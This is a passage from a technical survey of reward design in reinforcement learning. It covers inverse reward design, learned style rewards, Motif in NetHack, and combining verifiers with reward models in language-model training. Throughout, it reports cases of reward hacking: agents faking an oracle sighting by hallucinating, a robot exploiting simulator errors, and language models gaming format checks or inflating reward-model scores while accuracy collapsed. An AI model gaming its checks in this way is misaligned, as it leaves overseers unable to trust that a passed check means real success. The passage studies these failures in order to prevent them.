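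Here $M_i$ is the environment for which the designer wrote $\hat w_i$. Averaging the written weights would not work, because it would count meaningless zeros for terrain that a map lacks. Suppose the designer writes "grass 5, mud 0" for a map with grass and "grass 0, mud 5" for a map with mud. Averaging gives each terrain a penalty of 2.5. If both maps have the same layout as the one in the lava example, the formula gives each terrain a 98% chance of having a penalty of 5 and an average penalty of 4.9. On a new map with a 4-step short cut over one cell of grass and an 8-step road, an agent using the averaged reward takes the short cut, while an agent using the inferred reward keeps to the road, as it would with the true reward.

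Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Participants set the weights with sliders. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Because the researchers knew the true reward, the drop in regret directly measures the reduction in misspecification.

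Treating the single joint reward as evidence in the same way lowered its regret, but regret remained higher than with separate rewards, so the inference accounts for only part of the improvement. The robot planned with the posterior average, so none of the benefit came from caution.

In further grid-world studies with five terrains in total, separate design did better than joint design when each map contained three or four terrains, and about as well when each contained two or all five. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. In every study, participants saw the target trajectory, but real designers have to work out for themselves what good behaviour looks like, which may be much of the difficulty.

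### Choosing what to ask

A finished reward provides evidence mostly about the best behaviour in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who tunes a flight-booking program until it picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight. Her reward doesn't show how much she dislikes overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one. With the paper's method, she chooses between two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice gives information about how much she dislikes overnight flights.

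The method chooses each question to maximise the expected information about the true reward. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to even randomly chosen small questions led to less regret in new environments than the original method. But if the training environment contains no lava, no question about that environment can reveal how much the true reward penalises lava.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore has the program choose new environments. It proposes the environment expected to be most informative about the true reward, and the designer writes or revises a reward for it. In a simulated driving task, this reduced regret faster than proposing environments at random or picking the most crowded roads. When 14 robotics experts designed the rewards, this method also led to the fewest driving rule violations on average. Some of the proposed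 scenes exposed near misses that broke none of the rules. The method still depends on the pool of environments it chooses from, so someone has to include environments with lava.

### When two sources conflict

Multiplying likelihoods works badly when one source is confidently wrong. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. Suppose we add pasta as a third possibility. A program that interprets her words gives toast 89.9%, cake 0.1% and pasta 10%, while one that studies her habits gives toast 0.1%, cake 89.9% and pasta 10%. With equal prior probabilities, multiplying the two gives pasta 85%, although neither source favours it.

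Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a broader distribution over rewards instead, and they list four desirable properties:

- **Mixed weights.** Either source may be wrong about any feature, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If one source cares mostly about price and the other mostly about time, the distribution should include the compromises between them.
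- **Informativeness.** Where the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should too. In the strong version this holds for each feature separately. The medium version applies only if the two behaviours match on every feature, and the weak version only if all the mixed rewards also lead to that behaviour.
- **Balance.** The behaviours favoured by the two sources should be about equally common, even if one source uses larger numbers.

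Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. To draw one reward from the distribution, it does the following:

1. Draw a random proportion $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that optimises the first reward with probability $b$ and the second otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would produce the same average feature totals as the whole set.

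An agent that optimises the resulting reward has feature totals that lie between those of the two original agents. True return is linear in those totals, so it also lies between the two original returns, and no reward in the distribution can lead to a lower return than the worse of the two sources. This guarantee assumes the agent plans with the same degree of randomness as the inference does, and it is weak if both sources are bad.

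A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents that optimise the mixed rewards. MIRD-IF has all four properties, but informativeness only in the weak version:

| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Informativeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | Medium | No |
| Normal distribution around their average | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Pick a mixed reward at random | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
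| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

The researchers compared the methods in a small cooking grid. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps can be undone. Its planner avoids actions that make some of the candidate rewards harder to pursue later. One source assigns a reward of 3 to cake and 1 to pasta, and the other assigns 3 to toast and 1 to pasta. MIRD made dough, which can become either cake or toast but rules out pasta. MIRD-IF left the flour alone, in case both sources ranked the wrong food highest and Alice wanted pasta. MIRD's choice makes more progress, but MIRD-IF's is safer if the sources are unreliable. The experiment cannot show which is better, because it has no true reward and the researchers count each choice as a success on a different property.

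In another test, a hand-written reward gave cake a value of 1. A program inferred a second reward from a cake already in the kitchen, and this reward gave cake a value of about 0.1. Both favoured cake, and with most methods the robot baked one. Under the normal distribution, the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This left a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the robot did not bake one.

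### Errors the designer never noticed

Inverse reward design is suited to reward errors that have no effect in training, but it can misread errors that do. Suppose a designer writes the checkpoint bonus for the race track, trains a weak learner that drives to the finish, and is satisfied. Under a perfect planner, the written reward would make the car circle, so inference that assumes such a planner would indicate that the designer probably wants circling. The model allows for a weaker planner, but then someone must know how the designer's learner behaved. The study by Booth and colleagues suggests that this kind of reward error is common. Preference comparisons can correct it, because people judge the behaviour itself.

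The conclusions also depend on $\beta$. In the lava example, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduces the robot's confidence that grass carries a penalty of 5 from 98% to 62%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats mistakes as random, whereas designers may make systematic ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead models the proxy as depending on the true reward but not otherwise on the environment. Under that assumption, knowing the environment would not help the robot interpret the proxy.

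### Rewards outside the assumed class

Bayes' rule only reweights the candidate rewards it starts with. Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on true rewards that included interactions between features. When the inference wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, the method ended with little uncertainty but still performed badly in new environments. A cautious planner doesn't protect against this error, because the candidates all agree. When the candidates included interactions, the method could learn them even though the designer chose only among linear rewards.

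A missing feature causes the same problem. If political cost is not among the features in the pandemic simulation, no candidate reward can penalise it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) lets new features appear as the robot meets new batches of environments, and reports that the method adapted to them quickly, though only in 12 × 12 grids. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts earlier, with a guided procedure that helps non-experts turn a task description into measurable outcomes. The method then keeps all the weights that fit the person's preferences and narrows the set with further questions. It needs no model of how often people err, but a wrong answer could presumably exclude the right weights permanently.

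### Beyond small environments

Most of these experiments have been small because planning takes so much computation. In each round, He and Dragan's method solves one planning problem for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment. They could do this because their simulated cars were simple enough to plan for in large batches. They consider it intractable to run ordinary reinforcement learning inside the inference. MIRD runs inverse reinforcement learning in full for every reward it draws.

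Some recent work reduces the computation needed for parts of the approach, starting from other kinds of evidence. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns from demonstrations and derives its distribution over rewards from a distribution over action values. In a small grid with one cell of unknown reward, an agent that planned with the average reward valued cutting through the cell at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it cut through. When it used the average minus two standard deviations, the value of cutting through fell to 2.7 and it went around. The inferred rewards closely matched those from a slower reference method.

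For language models, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward from a distribution over reward models. If a response's reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the policy should train on

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the usual KL penalty, so designers don't have to tune a separate weight for uncertainty. Suppose one response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has 0.8 and 0.1. At $\lambda=1$ the first scores higher, 0.88 against 0.80. At $\lambda=0.25$, where the policy can move further from its starting point, the second wins by 0.78 to 0.50. The formula avoids the planning problems that make inverse reward design expensive, but it protects against an overrated response only if $\sigma$ is large for that response. Designers often estimate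 $\sigma$ roughly, from the disagreement in an ensemble, which can be small when all the models share an error.

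## Adding a learned reward to a task reward

Sometimes a designer knows exactly what an agent should achieve but can't write down how it should behave on the way. One line of code can reward a robot for walking at a chosen speed, but there is no simple formula for walking naturally. One solution is to write the task reward by hand, learn a second reward from data, and train on a weighted sum:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{learned}}\,r_{\text{learned}}$$

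The hand-written reward specifies the goal, while the learned reward covers how to reach it or which events along the way are worth seeking out. Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, a learned reward of this kind does not cancel out over a trajectory, so it can change which policy is best. This is useful when the task reward omits something the designers care about, but the policy that maximises the sum may maximise neither reward alone.

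### A style reward from motion recordings

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, developed a method called adversarial motion priors to animate simulated characters. The designer supplies a task reward and some recordings of movement, which need no labels and need not show the task. A neural network called the discriminator, $D$, learns to distinguish the recorded movements from the character's own. Its input is a pair of successive states, described by quantities such as joint angles and velocities, and its loss is

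$$L(D)=\mathbb E_{\text{rec}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big]+\frac{w_{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb E_{\text{rec}}\big[\lVert\nabla D(s,s')\rVert^2\big]$$

The first two terms push the score towards 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the character's. The third penalises steep changes in the score around recorded movements, which could make the character overshoot them. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, this term proved the most important for stable training. The style reward is then

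$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

Without the third term, the ideal discriminator has a simple form. If a movement has frequency $p_{\text{rec}}$ in the recordings and $p_\pi$ in the character's behaviour, the loss is smallest at

$$D=\frac{p_{\text{rec}}-p_\pi}{p_{\text{rec}}+p_\pi}$$

A movement that never occurs in the recordings scores −1 and earns 0. A movement that is equally common in the recordings and in the character's own motion scores 0 and earns 0.75, and one that is three times as common in the recordings earns 0.94. The character therefore earns the most for movements that it makes less often than they occur in the recordings.

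Training repeats four steps:

1. The character acts, and the program stores each transition with its task reward.
2. The discriminator scores each transition. The program converts the score into a style reward and adds it to the task reward, with a weight of 0.5 on each.
3. The discriminator trains on recorded transitions and on the character's transitions, including some from earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains on the summed reward.

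Because the discriminator keeps training, an odd movement that it wrongly rewards at first should lose that reward as the policy produces it more often. Fresh labels can correct a preference model in the same way, but the discriminator doesn't need a labeller.

Peng and colleagues point out that this loss minimises a chi-squared divergence between the recorded transitions and the character's. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also uses a chi-squared divergence, but their reference policy has to do the task reasonably well, whereas Peng and colleagues' recordings didn't have to show the whole task. In one task, the character had to hit a distant target, and the recordings contained only people walking and people punching. The character learned to walk up to the target and then punch it.

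### When the recordings lack a movement

The style reward can also prevent a character from doing its task. Peng and colleagues trained characters to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. Characters trained on 434 seconds of varied recordings walked, jogged or ran depending on the speed, and earned 0.90 of the maximum task reward. Those trained only on recordings of walking never learned to run and earned 0.46.

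A short calculation shows how this depends on the weights. Suppose running earns the full task reward of 1 but no style reward, and walking earns a task reward of $t$ and a style reward of 0.75. With equal weights, walking is better whenever

$$0.5\,t + 0.5\times 0.75 > 0.5$$

which means whenever $t$ is above 0.25. If the style weight is 0.2 and the task weight is 0.8, walking is better only when $t$ is above about 0.81. A designer who wants the character to reach its target speed would have to lower the style weight or record someone running.

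The style reward also has errors. When a character was trained to imitate a recorded front flip with no task reward, it sometimes only shuffled forwards, which avoided falling. When the researchers removed velocities from the discriminator's input, a character meant to roll along the ground tended to hold a fixed pose there instead. With large sets of recordings, the policy may also imitate only a few of the movements and ignore others that would suit the task better.

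### Dog recordings in place of 13 penalties

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied the method to a four-legged robot. The task reward depends only on how closely the robot follows a commanded velocity and turning rate:

$$r_{\text{task}} = w_v\,e^{-\lVert \hat v - v\rVert} + w_\omega\,e^{-|\hat\omega-\omega|}$$

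Here $\hat v$ and $\hat\omega$ are the commanded values, and $v$ and $\omega$ are the actual ones. A policy trained on this reward alone moved the simulated robot by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator.

Designers usually prevent such behaviour by adding hand-written terms to the reward. Escontrela and colleagues compared their method with a published reward that has 13 such terms, including penalties for torque, collisions and sudden changes of action, with coefficients ranging from 0.00000025 to 10. They replaced all 13 with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They converted the recordings to the robot's proportions. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35.

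The table shows the mechanical cost of transport in simulation, which is the energy used per unit of weight and distance.

| Training reward | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Task reward and 13 hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Task reward and style reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

A policy trained with the style reward used 21% to 32% less energy than one trained with the hand-written terms, although the style reward has no explicit energy term. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy learned efficient habits that dogs had evolved. The hand-written reward does penalise torque, but with a coefficient of only 0.00001, so a larger coefficient might have reduced the difference.

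The vibrating policy followed the commanded speed best, with an average error of at most 0.02 metres per second. The policy with the style reward was 0.03 to 0.09 metres per second too slow. The task reward alone therefore ranked the policies in the wrong order, because it omits energy use, which was measured directly, and damage to the robot.

Escontrela and colleagues considered the vibrating policy too violent to run on the real robot. The policy trained with the style reward ran on the robot, where it followed changing speed commands, steered through a course with sharp turns, and switched from a pace to a canter when the command rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. The style reward was not solely responsible for this transfer, because the researchers also varied the friction, the robot's mass and its motor strength during training and pushed the simulated robot at random. The energy comparison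 between the three rewards comes only from simulation.

### Weights set by hand

More recently, Ma, Tian and Gao (2025) used the method in *Manipulate as Human* to teach a robot arm to hammer a nail. They filmed two people hammering, in five clips of less than a second each, and mapped the people's joints to the robot's. The task reward depends on the force on the nail, up to a target, and on the distance between hammer and nail. It has no term for the back-swing, which people use to build up energy before they strike.

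In simulation, the policy trained with the style reward delivered 69% more impulse to the nail than a policy trained the same way without it, and 24% more impulse per unit of energy. Its path was also much closer to the human one. The absolute figures are implausible, so only the ratios may be meaningful. The reported impulse of 4,238 kg·m/s is about the momentum of a small car at 15 km/h. Ma and colleagues also show the real arm hammering in the human style, but they report no measurements for it.

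The task reward has a weight of 0.6 and the style reward a weight of 0.4, both set by hand before training. These weights are a poor guide to the actual balance between the rewards, because the force term within the task reward has its own hand-set weight of 100,000. Before discounting, a blow at the target force therefore earns 60,000, while the style reward can contribute at most about 61 over an episode of 152 steps. To know how much each reward matters, a designer has to compare the totals that realistic policies would earn from each.

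### A language model's preferences in NetHack

A learned reward can also encourage exploration. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to reward promising events in the dungeon game NetHack. The game displays a short text message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." Motif uses these messages in three stages:

1. The researchers collect game screens from agents at different stages of training. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compares 500,000 pairs of messages and picks the better one or neither.
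2. A small network learns a reward $r_\phi$ for each message from these preferences, using the Bradley-Terry model.
3. An agent trains on a weighted sum of the learned reward and the task reward.

Before the third stage, the researchers adjust the learned reward:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$N(m)$ is the number of times message $m$ has appeared in the episode, and $\epsilon$ is the median reward. The agent receives an eighth of the first reward when a message appears a second time and a twenty-seventh the third time, so repeating a message forever earns only about 1.2 times the first reward in total. This prevents loops like the one on the race track. Without the division by $N(m)^3$, the agent kept seeking out objects that it had no action to use.

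The threshold reduces noise but also removes penalties. It gives the messages that the language model ranked lowest, including ones about kicking the player's kitten, a reward of zero, the same as an unremarkable message.

Agents trained only on the learned reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. Agents trained with Motif made substantial progress in two tasks that reward the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward, with or without a standard novelty bonus, never succeeded in these tasks.

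The learned reward also discouraged one exploit of the game score. Killing the player's pet earns points and stops the pet from taking kills that would have earned the player more points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained only on the learned reward.

Changing the prompt changes what the agent learns to do. Agents collected 106% more gold when the prompt contained instructions to prefer gold than when it contained no hints, and they killed 150% more monsters when it contained instructions to prefer combat. Later work could therefore use such rewards to train separate skills.

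### Hallucinating the oracle

The hardest task gives a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues report that no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, while agents trained on the sum of the learned and task rewards succeeded in about 30% of games. But when they watched the agents play, they found that the agents almost never left the first level.

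The agents had learned to survive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, and then killed it and ate the corpse. While a player hallucinates, other monsters appear as random characters from the game. The agents then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to survive until it looked like the oracle. The program that checks for success detected an oracle next to the agent and gave the reward.

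Dharna and colleagues retell this case. Their account of the exploit matches the original, but they give a success rate of 40% instead of about 30%.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where optimising two rewards together produces bad behaviour that optimising either one alone does not. They report that agents trained on the task reward alone did not find the exploit. But those agents made no meaningful progress on the task, so this is weak evidence that the task reward was safe on its own.

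### Three policies and two rewards

A small example shows how a sum can select a harmful policy that neither reward would select alone. Suppose the agent can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Task reward | Learned reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

An agent trained on the task reward picks A, one trained on the learned reward picks B, and one trained on the sum of the two picks C. If A and B are harmless but C does damage that neither reward measures, a designer who tests each reward separately will not discover the damage.

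An agent that chose between A and B by coin toss would average 2 on each reward, and C wins because it scores better than that. If C scored 1.9 on both, no choice of weights would select it.

In the oracle case, unlike this example, the exploit earned as much task reward as finding the real oracle. The task reward already had a loophole, and the agents needed enough skill to reach it. Dharna and colleagues therefore attribute the exploit to stronger exploration. The learned reward may also have helped more directly. The messages it rewarded highly include several about killing monsters and prompts to eat a corpse, and the exploit requires both actions. Klissarov and colleagues did not test whether those messages led the agents to the exploit.

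The learned reward did affect which solution the agents found. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt without substantially changing its meaning, agents trained with the new preferences went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle, even though the task reward was the same. Exploration and composition therefore both seem to have contributed. To separate them, researchers could take an agent that already plays well, train it further on the task reward alone, and see whether it learns to hallucinate.

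### What weights, thresholds and constraints change

In the example with three policies, let $w$ be the weight on the task reward and $1-w$ the weight on the learned one. The weighted totals are

$$A:\;1+2w \qquad B:\;3-2w \qquad C:\;2.5$$

C has the highest combined reward for every $w$ between 0.25 and 0.75. The designer can avoid C only by giving one reward more than three times the weight of the other, which gives up much of the benefit of combining them.

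The weights in the oracle task were already very unequal, with a coefficient of 10 on the task reward of 50 and 0.1 on the learned reward. The agent received 0.1 for a message one standard deviation above average the first time it appeared, so seeing the oracle once gave as much reward as 5,000 such messages. Raising the task weight further would not have removed the exploit, because the agent received the same task reward for a hallucinated oracle as for a real one. Klissarov and colleagues varied the task weight only in the game-score task, where the two rewards worked best with similar coefficients. Larger task weights lowered the score until it matched that of agents trained without the learned reward.

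A designer could instead replace the sum with a gating rule, such as requiring a minimum learned reward and maximising the task reward among the policies that meet it. With a minimum of 1 or less, the agent picks A. With a minimum above 1 and up to 2.5, it picks C, and with a minimum above 2.5 and up to 3, it picks B. Gating, like the sum, can therefore still lead the agent to pick C. No rule that uses only the two scores can distinguish C from a harmless policy with the same scores.

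A constraint on the harm itself would exclude C whatever the weights, but the designer has to know about the harm to write one. After discovering the exploit, Klissarov and colleagues changed the task so that finding the oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on the sum still solved this version, though less often. The new success rate measures real progress on the task, whereas most of the original successes came from agents that were hallucinating.

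Designers need less foresight if they penalize the agent for straying from a reference policy. If the reference players rarely eat yellow molds and then seek out monsters, the penalty would discourage this exploit before anyone had seen it. But these players would have to reach the real oracle occasionally, just as the reference driver on the race track has to finish occasionally. Recorded games by skilled human players might provide a suitable reference policy.

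## Combining checkers and reward models in language model training

In NetHack's oracle task, a program checked for success, and the agent learned to pass the check without succeeding. Developers of language models also use checking programs, called verifiers, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics problems, the verifier compares the final answer with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. An answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A reward model can score answers that no program can check, and it can give two wrong answers different scores.

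### How often each judge is wrong

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check, often because the same answer can be written in several forms. Three language models answered each problem, for a total of 750 answers.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right verdicts overall |
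|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based verifier | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Best rule-based verifier | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

These rates imply that about 386 of the 750 answers were correct. The best verifier rejected about 122 of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. With the low threshold, the reward model rejected about 32 correct answers but accepted about 169 wrong ones. With the threshold raised to 7, it rejected more correct answers and accepted more wrong ones than the best verifier, so the reward model cannot replace a good verifier on these problems. It can still help rank answers that receive the same score from the verifier.

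That ranking matters because of how most of these systems train. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group passes, or every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of eight, so a verifier gives the least guidance on the hardest problems.

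### Routing by task

The simplest combination uses each judge where it works best. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, do this for models that answer questions about images:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{verifier}} & \text{if a program can check the answer}\\ r_{\text{model}} & \text{if the question is open-ended}\end{cases}$$

About three quarters of the 21,192 training questions have answers that a program can check. For the rest, the reward comes from either a reward model with 7 billion parameters or a much smaller network that measures how similar the model's answer is to a reference answer.

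Their method, HARMO, adds a reward for following the required format and a penalty for short wrong answers. They introduced the penalty because trained models had drifted towards brief, incomplete answers. If $\ell$ is the length of a wrong answer and $\ell_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest correct answer in the group, the penalty is $\ell_{\min}-\ell$, up to a fixed maximum, or zero if the wrong answer is at least as long as the shortest correct one.

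The best 3-billion-parameter HARMO model improved by 9.5% on average across general and mathematical benchmarks, and by 16% on the mathematical ones. These figures measure how well the model answers questions, and the improvement comes from the full method, including the format and length terms.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes a finer division of tasks. Its developers use rule-based verifiers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks that they cannot verify, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. In a 450-step training test, the model-based verifiers gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based mathematics verifier.

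Routing avoids weighing two scores for the same answer. But only one scorer assesses each answer's correctness, so nothing corrects that scorer's errors. A correct answer that the verifier rejects gets no reward, even if the reward model would have rated it highly.

### Penalties for exploits already seen

Designers can also keep the verifier as the main reward and subtract penalties for exploits they have observed. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, do this for multiple-choice medical questions. They want the model to reason in a marked section and then answer, but earlier work had found two ways in which models avoided this. Some models stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others put their reasoning outside the section. The composite reward for a response $y$ is

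$$r(y) = w_b\,r_{\text{binary}}(y) - w_a\,P_{\text{answer}}(y) - w_s\,P_{\text{structure}}(y)$$

The binary reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. To calculate $P_{\text{answer}}$, a small language model converts the reasoning section into a vector and compares it with the vectors of typical phrases used to announce an answer. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the reasoning section.

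Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. The penalties need no labelled data, and a designer can see why a response lost points. But like Osei's penalty for hiding dirt, they cover only the exploits their designer listed. A model could avoid both penalties by putting several plausible sentences in the right place, even if they didn't affect its choice of answer.

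### Adding the scores, or gating them

The remaining two methods score the same answer with both a checker and a reward model. The first adds the two scores. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) are an early example from safety training, in which the developers added a score for following written rules to a reward model's score. The second method, gating, uses the checker's result to set the range of rewards an answer can receive and the reward model's score to set the value within that range. Tao and colleagues use gating in their method, HERO.

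Suppose a model writes four answers, A to D, and the verifier accepts A and D. To add the verifier's scores to the reward model's, we rescale the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then weight the verifier by 0.4 and the reward model by 0.6.

| Answer | Verifier | Reward model | Rescaled score | Weighted sum | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
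| C | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 1.05 |

The sum ranks B, which is wrong, above A, which is right, because the reward model strongly prefers B. HERO keeps both accepted answers well above both rejected ones. If $s$ is the reward model's score for an answer, HERO's reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer}\\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if the verifier accepts it}\end{cases}$$

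Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among answers to the same prompt that received the same verdict, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table uses $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, so rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges do not overlap as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1.

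Giving the verifier a larger weight in the sum would also have corrected the ranking. In this group, any weight above 0.44 puts A ahead of B, and with rescaled scores, a weight above 0.5 ranks every accepted answer above every rejected one in any group. Tao and colleagues tested sums with verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Models trained with these sums scored between 60.2% and 61.4% on the 250 hard-to-check problems, compared with 73.2% for HERO.

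The result for a verifier weight of 0.9 is puzzling if the researchers rescaled the reward model's scores, because the weighted sum would then have ranked accepted answers first, as HERO does. If they used raw scores, a gap of more than 9 points between two answers would outweigh the verifier. Either way, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate, because HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

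*VeriGate* (2026) reports a similar result for rewards on individual reasoning steps. Using the verifier as a gate worked better than adding its whole-answer verdict to every step's reward.

### What HERO's results measure

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems at a time and tested it on two sets of questions with hard-to-check answers. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer. The table shows average accuracy, which was 47.1% before reinforcement learning.

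| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead was much smaller after training on hard-to-check problems, where a second source of reward ought to help most. The researchers chose these problems by generating a solution to each candidate and keeping those whose solutions failed the verifier. Some may therefore have been hard to solve but easy to check, which may be one reason for the smaller lead.

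Some of the individual differences are also small. One of the two test sets has only 250 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. After training on easy-to-check problems, HERO scored 73.2% on this set and the verifier alone scored 61.0%, a gap too large to be easily explained by chance. After training on hard-to-check problems, HERO and the reward model alone scored about the same (59.0% and 59.2%). With a second, weaker base model, HERO had the highest average in every comparison, but it scored below both baselines on this test set after training on easy-to-check problems.

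All these figures measure accuracy, not reward hacking, which Tao and colleagues demonstrate only for training on the reward model alone. On hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%, and was close to zero by step 150. On easy-to-check problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there. In the main results, the model trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone scored 79.6% on the same test, so these results presumably come from before the collapse or from a different run.

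HERO's accuracy shows that it had not collapsed when the researchers tested it. To find out whether gating prevents the collapse, they could train HERO for the same length of time on the same hard-to-check problems and plot its accuracy against its reward.

### When every answer fails

Gating the reward on the verifier's verdict stops a rejected answer from outranking an accepted one. When the verifier rejects every answer in a group, the reward model's scores alone determine which answer training makes more likely.

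HERO seems to gain most from having the reward model rank the answers that the verifier rejects. Allowing it to rank only those answers raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check questions and from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-check ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that ranking rejected answers matters more than ranking accepted ones. Among the 750 answers described earlier, about a quarter of those that the best verifier rejected were correct, and a good reward model can recover some of that lost signal.

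But a small $\alpha$ may not limit the reward model's influence in such a group. Gulhane and Indurthi point out that standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the verifier had rejected all four answers in the example, HERO's rewards would lie between −0.05 and 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.038. Dividing by such a small number would raise B's advantage to 1.43, which is larger than the 1.09 that D, the best correct answer, receives in the original group.

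HARMO subtracts the average without dividing. Applied to HERO's rewards, that rule would give B an advantage of only 0.055, about a tenth of D's 0.55 in the original group. Tao and colleagues may not have divided either. In their formula, HERO's prompt weight multiplies the rewards, so division would cancel it, yet they report that the weight raised accuracy on the 250 problems from 69.4% to 73.2%. Alternatively, they may have applied the weight after dividing, or the gain, which is about one standard error, may be due to chance.

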